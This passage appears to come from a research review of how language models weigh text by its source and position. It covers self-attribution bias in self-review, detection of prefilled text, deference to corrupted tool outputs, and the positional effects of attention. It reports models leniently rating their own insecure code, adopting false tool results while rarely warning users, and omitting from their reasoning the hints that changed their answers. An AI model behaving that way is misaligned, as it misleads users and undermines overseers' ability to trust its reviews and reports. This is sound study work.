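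Wording had a larger effect in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where attributing a visible answer to another model removed the answer's influence. The two results may be compatible, because that answer was in the model's own turn and the patches were in the user's. A label may cancel the effect of placing text in the model's turn but not reproduce that effect when the text is in the user's turn.

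Khullar and colleagues then had each model rate patches by the other models as well as its own. For each combination of writer and rater, they calculated how much the rating rose when the patch moved from a fresh user turn to the rating model's earlier turn. The increases were largest when models rated their own patches, and often disappeared when they rated other models' patches. A developer who tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of other models' code could therefore miss the bias.

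Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated insecure code with different limits on its reasoning. The bias weakened in some cases, and the researchers suggest that this happened because a long stretch of new reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code. The comparison tested only this model.

Self-attribution bias differed from the blind spot in two ways. Reasoning models showed the bias but had little or no blind spot. The blind spot also appeared when GPT-4.1 had written the error, whereas self-attribution bias was strongest for text the model had produced itself. The two effects may therefore have different causes, even though both make a model less critical of text in its own turn.

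### Whether models recognise their own text

If the bias depends on who really wrote the text, models may be able to recognise their own writing. Researchers first studied this ability in connection with self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own text over others. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own output and linked this ability to self-preference. Self-preference isn't always a mistake, since a stronger model may favour its own answers because they are better. Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this problem by keeping the text the same.

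Later studies had mixed results on whether models can recognise their own text. Laine and colleagues (2024) found that several models could tell their own text from human writing better than chance. Bai and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading models and found that most did no better than chance at picking a text's author from a list of models.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of this disagreement to differences in format. They showed models either one text or two and asked them to identify their own writing. The texts were either in the user's turn or in the model's own earlier turns. Models did better when they could compare two texts, and they also did better when the texts were in the user's turn.

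In these experiments, models also tended to claim the better text as their own. A model that always does this will be right nearly every time against a much weaker model and wrong most of the time against a stronger one, even if it recognises nothing about its own style. Accuracy followed this pattern, and was close to perfect against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. When models compared two texts, those that picked their own text as better also tended to identify it as their own.

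Quality didn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. With two texts in the user's turn, the estimates for 21 of 23 model configurations were still above chance. But every estimate was within 5 points of chance when a single text appeared in the model's own turn, the format closest to the one in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias.

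Training can strengthen both recognition and self-preference. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to identify its own text in pairs, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average in a separate judging task. When the researchers trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher. This suggests that treating a text as its own can increase a model's preference for it. But the training rewarded the model for selecting a particular kind of text, and it may have learned to select that text whatever the question. The effect was largest when the training format resembled the judging task, which fits this simpler explanation. A small Llama model's rankings mostly shifted in the opposite direction.

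### Noticing text that someone else wrote

Experiments with prefilled text rely on the model treating that text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget games, and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then prefilled the model's turn with text that argued for the opposite choice.

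The researchers measured whether the model detected inserted text and whether it resisted it. A model detects the text if, when asked, it identifies the text as not its own. It resists the text if it moves away from the position the text takes, whether or not it identifies the text as foreign. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the texts that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were inserted, and never misidentified its own text as foreign. With more explicit questions and time to reason, it detected up to 95 per cent of the passages inserted into its reasoning.

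Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models and conditions, with a correlation of 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference while accepting the inserted text as its own. Anthropic's models detected the inserted reasoning more often when another model had rewritten it in a different style, but resistance didn't consistently change. Resistance depended much more on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

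In longer transcripts, models relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and attributions changed when the researchers removed the tags. Claude Opus 4.5 also did well on coding transcripts but was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results don't fit a robust sense of authorship across contexts.

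Models also rarely mentioned text they hadn't written unless someone asked. In a more controlled test on shared conversations, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, separated original turns from replaced ones with an AUROC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model has accepted a prefilled turn as its own just because it continues normally.

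### Four possible causes of the bias

The simplest explanation of self-attribution bias is the changed context. A fresh user turn presents the work as something to assess, while a follow-up question comes after the model has apparently finished the task. This difference wasn't enough to explain the coding results, because patches by other models often didn't receive higher ratings when placed in the model's turn. But context may contribute in some computer-use tests, where ratings shifted even though the rating model had not produced the actions. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session partly because of the blind spot, but doesn't measure it directly.

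Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed self-preference to familiarity, but familiarity alone can't explain why the rating changes with the format. The wording of a model's own patch is just as familiar in the user's turn, where the model rates it more strictly. Familiarity could still strengthen the effect of which turn the patch is in, and a patch may also be easier to predict when it directly follows the request that produced it.

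The model might instead recognise its own style and judge the work more leniently, which would explain why the bias is strongest for the model's own patches. The main evidence against this is that models, when asked, can barely recognise a single text in their own turn. But Wang and colleagues found that models can respond differently to inserted text without identifying it as foreign, so a model's ratings could also be sensitive to its own style even when the model can't identify the text as its own.

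Khullar and colleagues favour commitment as the explanation, meaning the human tendency to defend a decision after making it. A person who has written a patch remembers doing so and may want to appear consistent. In the later-turn format, the model has only the text in its context, so any commitment must come from the turn marker and the content of the patch. Commitment is therefore hard to distinguish from a response to familiar style in the model's own turn.

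Rewriting the patches could help to separate two explanations for the inflated rating: familiar style and commitment to a particular solution. An experimenter could have another model change the variable names, comments and layout of a model's own patch without changing what the code does, then put the patch back in the original model's turn. The rating should fall if it was inflated by familiar style, but stay inflated if the cause was commitment, because the solution would be the same.

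## Experiments that compare documents, users and tools as sources

A model's answer also depends on how much weight it gives to text it didn't write. An assistant's context may contain a claim from the user, a passage from a document and a web search result, all of which may conflict with what the model learned in training.

Most earlier experiments tested a model's parametric knowledge against one outside source, either a document or a user. Separate experiments can't show which outside source has more influence if their questions and wording differ. They also can't show what a model does when the document and the user disagree. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested all three sources together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who removed models' replies from conversations.

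### Three sources in one prompt

The researchers gave 27 models, counting reasoning modes separately, 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems, all multiple choice. Each question appeared alone, with a right or wrong claim attributed to either the user or a document, and with every combination of claims from both sources in both orders. A user's claim might read "The answer is bank, I assume", and a document's "The answer is bank, documents say". The prompt contained no actual document, so the experiment tests only the effect of the source label.

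For each model, Li and colleagues estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o-mini on the everyday questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 34, a correct document claim by 18 and a correct user claim by 12. The model's own knowledge therefore made up 34 ÷ (34 + 18 + 12), or about 53 per cent, of the total. The user-to-document ratio was 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.66. A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence than the user.

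| Model | Everyday questions: own share | User-to-document ratio | Mathematics: own share | User-to-document ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.75 | 75% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 0.66 | 51% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 38% | 1.22 | 11% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-trained | 54% | 0.86 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31% | 0.93 | 26% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 34% | 0.51 | 57% | 0.99 |

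The document had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Training after the base stage strengthened this preference, and the Llama family's average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on their own knowledge. But the smallest Qwen3 base model had an own share of 77 per cent in mathematics, although it answered only 32 per cent of the problems correctly. A model can have a high own share because it makes little use of either claim.

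Wording may explain part of the preference for documents. In the everyday questions, users "assume" or "reckon", which sounds less certain than the documents' "state" or "indicate". When GPT-4o rewrote the claims to include details from the question, the average ratio rose to 0.97 for everyday questions and 0.99 for mathematics.

Placement mattered more than the label. The table shows each outside source's median share of influence on the everyday questions.

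| Source of the claim | Claim came first | Claim came last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|
| User | 19.9% | 29.1% |
| Document | 21.7% | 35.8% |

Moving a claim from first place to last, next to the question, added 9 points when the claim was labelled as the user's and 14 when it was labelled as a document's. Changing the label from user to document added 2 points in first place and 7 in last. A user's claim in last place therefore outweighed a document's claim in first place, and the pattern was the same in mathematics.

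Testing the sources together also showed that their effects are not additive. On the everyday questions, a wrong claim in a document changed the model's probability distribution over answers by 5.65 bits, and a wrong claim from the user changed it by 4.45. Both together changed it by only 5.84, perhaps because one claim alone already shifts most of the probability that can be shifted. When the user gave the right answer and the document a wrong one, the change was 2.05 bits. Testing the document alone would have greatly overestimated its effect when the user disagrees with it.

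### When following a source is rational

Models kept a correct answer in only 31 to 41 per cent of cases on average when a single source contradicted it. They adopted the source's answer in 78 to 90 per cent of cases when their own was wrong and the source was right. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable" because those models accept good and bad claims alike.

But giving up a correct answer can be rational if, as with the advice given to Gemma, the source is reliable enough compared with the model's confidence in its own answer.

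The models in Li and colleagues' experiment had no information about how reliable the sources were. Half of the single claims were wrong, and each wrong claim gave the incorrect answer that the model found most plausible. The results therefore show that the models were easy to mislead, but not that they gave the sources more weight than they deserved. To show that, an experiment has to state the source's reliability, use obviously absurd claims, or supply facts that determine the answer regardless of what the source says.

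### Tools that return wrong answers

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that can call tools while they work. The agents answered factual questions using web search, summarised documents with help from another model (a sub-agent), and did arithmetic by running code. The researchers changed the relevant part of each tool's output and left the rest intact.

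The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the final answer. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives override rates for plausible errors, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
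| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.3% | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 44.1% | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.6% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.5% | 33.8% | 42.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 59.1% | 37.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 19.1% | 49.1% |
| Average of all 14 models | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates of 33 to 40 per cent.

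Some of this deference was reasonable, because facts can change after a model's training ends. The researchers also rewrote all the relevant search results to support the same false answer, so several websites appeared to agree. But the override rate stayed above 50 per cent even for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after a corrupted search.

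Absurd errors are better evidence that models trust tools too much. When Yang and colleagues replaced the answer with one from an unrelated question, so that search results named "11" as the German chancellor, agents still adopted the false answer 12.6 per cent of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 24.5 per cent of results that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101, although the models correctly solved an average of 85 per cent of the same problems without a tool. A code executor deserves a lot of trust because it almost never makes arithmetic errors, but a rough estimate would have exposed many of these wrong results.

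### Passages that should not decide the answer

A passage can also influence a decision without making any claim about it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models an unrelated report before asking them to choose between a cautious and a less cautious action. In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets or use it on all eighty. The report describes new procedures in workshops and factories, which either failed after a promising start or kept working well.

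Without a report, the eight models chose the less cautious action 43 per cent of the time on average. The average fell to 19 per cent after reports of failure and rose to 69 per cent after reports of success. The effect was larger than average in some commercial models, which ran with reasoning off. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50 per cent to almost zero after reports of failure, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 41 to 83 per cent after reports of success.

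The appropriate size of the shift is hard to determine. The reports include a warning that they concern unrelated processes, but a reader who learns that new procedures often fail late in a run has some reason to test a new procedure first. Zheng and colleagues therefore added tasks with one correct answer. In one, a shopper needs the cheapest charger that supplies at least 65 watts and meets a few other requirements. Charger A qualifies, while Charger B is cheaper but supplies only 60 watts. Before choosing, the model reads reviews about things such as packaging and the tone of customer service.

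Across five open models, reviews that criticised the right product or praised the wrong one raised the probability of a wrong choice from 9.1 to 19.9 per cent. The specifications determine the right choice, so this is clear evidence that the reviews had too much influence. Criticism of the wrong product also made models more likely to choose it, by 17 points compared with 19 for praise, so being mentioned mattered far more than what the review said. However, the researchers calculated these probabilities from the answer labels alone, so the models could not work through the requirements before answering.

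In another test, passages about everyday activities raised the same models' acceptance of false claims about wind energy from 14 to 28 per cent. Zheng and colleagues say the passages don't support the claims, but the example they print is less clear-cut. It pairs the false claim that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours with a passage about a sawmill gearbox that needs frequent oil changes. A model might reasonably treat this as weak evidence by analogy, so the example about chargers is more convincing.

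### The same text from a user, a document or a tool

Both teams also presented the same content in different ways. Zheng and colleagues put their reports either in a user message, introduced as an external document, or in a tool response. The table shows the shift in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more caution after reports of failure and less caution after reports of success.

| Model | Failure: user document | Failure: tool response | Success: user document | Success: tool response |
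|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24.4 | −13.9 | 28.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 8.4 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the tool label doesn't reliably remove the influence, but the label usually reduced it. The average shift fell from 29 to 8 points after reports of failure and from 21 to 10 after reports of success. The label may not be the cause, because the position of the report and the structure of the conversation changed with it.

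Yang and colleagues found a different pattern with false content. They compared the same content when it came from a tool, came from the user, or appeared under a heading that marked it as context. The table gives average adoption rates for six models.

| False content | From a tool call | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
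| Output of code | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only the code results depended heavily on the presentation. Models almost never accepted a wrong calculation from a user, but accepted two in five from a code executor. This may be because models sensibly expect executors to calculate correctly. But the versions differed in more than the label, including whether the model had access to a tool. In the main code experiment, the prompt told agents to use the executor, and the false number came back as the output of a program the agent had just written, so the agent may have accepted it partly because it trusted its own program.

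These comparisons don't support a fixed ranking of users, documents and tools. A tool's response had less influence than a user's document in one experiment, about the same in two others and far more in the fourth. Pasting tool output into a user message may therefore be a poor test of how an agent will treat the same output from a real tool call.

### Teachers, judges and nationalities

A prompt can also say who a user or author is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. They attributed it to a teacher or a classmate in English grammar questions, and to a judge or a lawyer in questions from China's national judicial examination. The suggestion was either the correct answer or a random letter, and the difference in accuracy between the two shows how much it influenced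 the model.

| Model and subject | Teacher or judge | Classmate or lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, law | 28 points | 14 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, grammar | 4 points | 3 points |
| Llama-3-8B, grammar | 32 points | 3 points |
| Spark-13B, grammar | 27 points | 12 points |
| Qwen-7B, grammar | 17 points | 7 points |

The higher authority had more influence in every row, though only slightly more for GPT-4 Turbo in grammar, where the model already answered about 91 per cent of the questions correctly. In law, its unaided accuracy was only about 33 per cent, so relying on help made more sense there. Trusting a teacher over a classmate is also sensible if teachers are right more often. The models had no way to detect that the letter was random in half of the versions.

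GPT-4 Turbo relied on the answer less when the prompt attributed it to anyone. When the prompt stated the answer without naming a source, the difference was 42 points in law and 10 in grammar. An unattributed answer may look like an answer key, whereas "my classmate thinks" marks it as an opinion.

Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer, reflect and then consider the suggestion, but put all three steps in one prompt, so the model could see the suggestion before it gave its first answer. On law questions, a correct unattributed suggestion raised the accuracy of even that first answer from 33 to 74 per cent. The experiment measures the influence of a suggestion, but not whether it made the model change an answer it had already given.

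Yang and colleagues labelled their false search results with a source and told six models to take the label into account. On average, the models adopted 72.4 per cent of the results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1 per cent of those labelled X, the social network. Reliability scores made little more difference. The models adopted 73.7 per cent of results with a score of 0.95 and 71.5 per cent of those with a score of 0.10. If a score of 0.10 means that a result is probably wrong, the models gave those results far too much weight. Some models may have had no other answer to offer, but they could still have said they were unsure.

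An author's identity can also influence a model's judgement when it gives no information about the author's expertise. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social, political and health topics. The models gave similar ratings when the texts had no stated author. Attributing the same texts to a Chinese person lowered agreement in all four models, particularly in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Doubts about an author's knowledge might justify a lower rating on a particular subject, but it is hard to justify lower ratings across many topics by nationality alone.

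### Whether models report the source that moved them

A user could correct for a source's influence if the model disclosed it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested for such disclosure by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

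Both models are now old. Later experiments show that a model can discuss a source in its reasoning and still not tell the user about a problem with it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, when two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong result from code, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of cases and contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that adopted false search or code results warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

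The two GPT-5.4 models' reasoning mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4 to 15 per cent of cases. But OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, while the Qwen models' full reasoning is available, so the difference may be due to summaries leaving out mentions of conflicts.

Zheng and colleagues read 48 passages of reasoning by Qwen3-32B. In all of them, the model openly used the unrelated report to support a recommendation. In 25, it first acknowledged a limit of the evidence, for example that the evidence showed a correlation and not a rule, and then relied on it. Reports of success shifted the model's choices by 55 points with reasoning on, compared with 31 points with reasoning off.

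A model's comments about a source may not reflect what influenced its decision. In one case, Qwen3-32B justified double-checking an entry in an organisational chart by claiming that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report. Neither message contained this claim, and the model had also chosen to double-check the entry without the report.

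## Explanations from architecture, training and measurements inside models

What a model writes about its reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its answer, so researchers have also looked for causes in how models are built and trained and in what they compute. Most of this work concerns where information is placed in the prompt.

### How causal attention favours early tokens

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and represent each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The weights add up to 1, and causal attention limits the average to the token itself and earlier tokens.

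If every token in an eight-token prompt divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, the first token gives itself a weight of 1 because it can attend only to itself. The second gives 1/2 to each of the first two, the third gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and so on. The first token therefore receives a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8 ≈ 2.72, while the last receives only the 0.125 it gives itself.

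The model predicts the next token from its representation of the last token. After one layer, that representation contains an equal share of all eight tokens, so these totals don't yet give the first token an advantage in the model's answer. The advantage appears in the second layer, where the last token's representation becomes an average of all eight first-layer representations. The first token is part of all eight and the last token is part of only one, so the first token's share is 2.72 ÷ 8, or 34 per cent, and the last token's is 0.125 ÷ 8, or 1.6 per cent.

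Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this advantage grows with every layer until, in the limit of infinitely many layers, the first token has all the influence. This happens because each step back through the layers leads from a token to itself or to an earlier one. The first token has nothing before it, so a path that reaches it stays there. The proof requires every readable token to receive at least a little attention, which the standard formula for attention weights guarantees. Limiting how many earlier tokens each token can read slows the process but doesn't stop it.

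Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. The deeper networks favoured early items more, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem cannot fully describe large models, because a model that drew only on its first token could not answer any question. The theorem covers only attention and omits two other parts of a transformer that affect position.

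### Why recent tokens also have influence

One of these parts is the positional encoding, which provides the attention mechanism with token positions. A decay mask, for example, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) rotates the representations by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though much more weakly.

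With a decay mask and *t* layers, influence peaks roughly *t* ÷ (e^*m* − 1) tokens back, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If *m* is 0.5, the peak is about 37 tokens back in a network with 24 layers and 74 in one with 48. Raising *m* to 1 brings it to about 14 tokens in the 24-layer network. The peak therefore moves further back with more layers and closer with stronger decay. Its position is approximate because the proof determines influence only up to constant factors. In a long prompt, the formula gives a curve that falls on both sides of the peak, whereas Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped curve.

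The residual connection can produce a U-shaped pattern. Each layer adds its result to the representation it received instead of replacing it, so a token keeps some of its own information from layer to layer. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived a formula for the exact share of each token in a network with causal attention and residual connections. The table applies the formula to the eight-token prompt and gives each token's share as a percentage of the last token's final representation. In the last row, each layer keeps half of a token's old representation and takes the other half from attention.

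| Network | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Two layers, attention only | 34.0 | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 14.7 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 31.6 |

This calculation does not depend on training or on a positional encoding. Chowdhury checked it on an untrained version of the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B by measuring how much a small change to each of 2,048 tokens altered the final representation. Ranking the positions by measured influence gave almost exactly the same order as the formula, and removing RoPE, the model's positional encoding, made almost no difference.

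The trained version of the same model also had a U-shaped profile. The most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training and about 1,000 times as much afterwards. Chowdhury argues that training can't easily correct the imbalance, because a position with little influence on the output also receives a weak learning signal. But the imbalance grew tenfold, so training may have added its own bias. The comparison covers one small model, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measured this way predicts whether a model can retrieve a fact.

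The residual connections in the formula also don't explain by themselves why models use the last document in a prompt well. In the table, they benefit only the very last token, and the token just before it has the smallest share of all. The last token of a chat prompt is usually punctuation or a turn marker, whereas the document that experimenters move to the end may be hundreds of tokens long. In the trained model, the last token's high influence had spread over the final 10 to 15 per cent of the prompt, and the model must have learned this from text.

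The strength of the residual connections also affects how much of a token's direct contribution survives. If every layer keeps half of the old representation, less than one part in 16 million of that contribution is left after 24 layers, compared with 29 per cent if every layer keeps 95 per cent. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured the balance between the old representation and the attention update in each layer of ten trained models. For example, the old representation might have size 10, the attention update size 2 and their sum size 11. Attention then contributes 2 by itself and adds 1 to the total. The average, 1.5, is about 14 per cent of 11, so attention has a weight of 0.14 in that layer.

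They used these weights to predict how much influence each position would have, and compared the predictions with measurements for 30 combinations of model and text collection. They defined the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The error was 0.09 with the measured weights, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 when every layer kept half of the old representation. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention inside six models, the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would increase or decrease in all 24 comparisons.

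This is the best evidence that causal attention, residual connections and positional encodings together determine how influence is spread over a prompt. The explanation depends on training as well as architecture, because the weights come from trained models. For models that use RoPE, the prediction also includes measured attention. Most prompts were 256 tokens long, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection with retrieval accuracy to future work. They also mention that Kim and colleagues (2026) identified layer normalisation, which rescales representations between operations, as a separate cause of recency.

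### Whether primacy and anchoring are inevitable

*Bias by Necessity*, the preprint that moved an anchor through eight sentences, makes the stronger claim that primacy and anchoring are unavoidable in any model with causal attention, but its proofs don't establish this.

The paper's argument starts from a lemma that an earlier token always receives more attention in total than a later one. This is true when every token divides its attention equally, but the general proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two tokens being compared, an assumption the paper doesn't state. Suppose a prompt has three tokens. The first gives all its attention to itself. The second gives 10 per cent to the first and 90 per cent to itself. The third gives 10 per cent to the first, 80 per cent to the second and 10 per cent to itself. The first token then receives 1.2 units in total and the second receives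 1.7, which contradicts the lemma even though the pattern satisfies all the paper's stated assumptions about attention.

The theorem on primacy is that, for some inputs, changing the order changes the output. This is nearly the same as one of its assumptions, that the output depends on position. The theorem also doesn't show that early items have more influence than later ones, because the paper defines primacy bias as any change in the output when a sequence is reversed. A model that always followed the last item would meet this definition. Reading also requires some dependence on order, since a model without it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

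When a question's tokens attend to an anchor, information about the anchor enters the model's representation of the question. Later steps can discard that information, so this attention does not guarantee that any of it reaches the estimate. This contradicts the theorem on anchoring, which infers from the attention that the estimate must carry at least a minimum amount of information about the anchor.

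The paper's example of this minimum is also impossible in a typical anchoring experiment. The paper roughly estimates the minimum at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a model with 32 layers, but an anchor that is high half the time and low the other half can convey at most 0.69 nats. Even a valid minimum could be too small to matter. For instance, Bose's median anchoring index of exactly 0 for familiar quantities is compatible with a tiny change in the model's probabilities.

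The extension to people relies on a fitted decay rate of 0.0127 as well as the scaling constant of about 7 to 11. If the rate applies per sentence, the predicted effect falls by only 8.5 per cent over the eight sentences. The curve is then almost straight, so it's hard to see how it could fit the results much better than a straight line. If the rate applies to a smaller unit, such as a token, the paper needs to justify multiplying it by four items of human working memory.

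Other evidence also counts against a fixed advantage for early text:

- The paper infers that primacy should grow with the length of the prompt, but Veseli and colleagues found that it faded once the prompt filled more than half of the context window.
- The effect of order in Fitch's experiment varied about fivefold with the wording of the prompt, although the model was the same throughout.
- *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models when they searched for evidence and when they received all five documents at once. During searches, the order of documents on the first page of results affected nine of the models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received everything at once, the experiment detected an effect of the first document in only one.

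The two parts of the search experiment differed in more than timing, and an effect can exist without being detected. Still, the models had the same architecture in both parts, so architecture alone can't determine how much order matters.

### What training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, propose that models favour the beginning and end of a prompt because training rewards it. To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, so the models had learned nothing about position from ordinary text.

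In a free recall task, the models had to reproduce the whole list in any order. They did so almost perfectly, usually starting with the first item. In a running span task, they had to reproduce only the last one to seven items, and they recalled later items better. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now tended to start from either end.

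The recency result follows almost directly from the task, which never required the models to recall anything earlier. Primacy is harder to explain. Free recall gives every item equal importance, and the researchers shuffled the items in the target answers, so the training examples did not favor starting with the first one. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy comes from a combination of the task and causal processing, so their explanation mostly complements the one from architecture.

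The U shape may also reflect limited capacity. The GPT-2 models could recall the whole list when that was their only task, and recalled the middle less accurately only when they also had to learn the running span task. The larger Llama model could do both. The results were similar when the models had to continue a sequence of symbols from a short excerpt, which is closer to how language models normally train. Accuracy was close to perfect with excerpts from anywhere in the sequence, or mostly from near the end. Mixing these two kinds of excerpts produced a U-shaped accuracy curve, which was again much shallower in the Llama model.

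These experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce the curve, but they do not show that ordinary training text contains such a mixture. Ordinary text plausibly demands recent information, because predicting the next word often depends on the last few sentences. The experiments did not measure how often it also requires a model to recall information from an arbitrary earlier point.

Wu and colleagues also found that position bias depended on the training data. Their two-layer networks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve when the matching item in training was always either first or last, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Architecture made a bias towards the first position easier to learn than one towards the last. Without a positional encoding, the networks with causal attention learned to favour only the first position, even though the last was just as useful.

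This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding that the U is present before training, but the two studies measured different things. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position affects an untrained network's output, while Wu and colleagues measured whether trained networks found the right answer. A position with little average influence may still supply a fact when the answer depends on it. Gemini-2.5-flash, for instance, found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth of a million-token prompt. The U-shaped profile is therefore better understood as a tendency that training can strengthen or overcome than as a limit on what a model can retrieve.

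### Models with other designs

If causal attention causes primacy, models without it should behave differently. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list in order and keeps a running summary instead of looking back at each item, recalled the beginning of the list best and usually started its recall there. T5, which can look in both directions when reading the list, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start from any of them.

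The comparison supports a link between primacy and reading in one direction, but not the specific mechanism in Wu and colleagues' theorem, because the recurrent network also favoured early items even though it does nothing like the repeated averaging in the eight-token example. The two networks also differ in more than reading direction, so another difference in their design could be the cause.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) compared four transformers with Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma, three models that keep a running summary as the recurrent network does. They repeated one word at several points in a sequence of random words, ended the prompt with the same word, and measured the probability each model gave to each word that had followed it earlier. Averaging over thousands of random sequences removed the effect of the words' meanings.

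All seven models tended to continue with a word that had followed one of the earlier occurrences. Mistral favoured late occurrences despite its causal attention, while Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones. Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions, which is the opposite of a U-shaped pattern, and the end when there were many. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the other models.

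In their other experiment, each prompt contained five short groups of words, with 200 random words between one group and the next, and ended with a cue from one of the groups. The results section reports that Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma were generally best at retrieving from groups near the end and weaker for earlier ones, while Mamba and Falcon-Mamba had particular trouble with groups near the end. The abstract, however, describes retrieval as reliably worst for groups in the middle.

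Diffusion language models would be another useful comparison. They fill in masked text over several passes, and most let every token attend to the tokens before and after it. If causal attention is a main cause of primacy, a diffusion model trained on the same text as an ordinary model should show less of it. If the diffusion model showed just as much, the training text would be a more likely explanation.

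### Removing parts of a model

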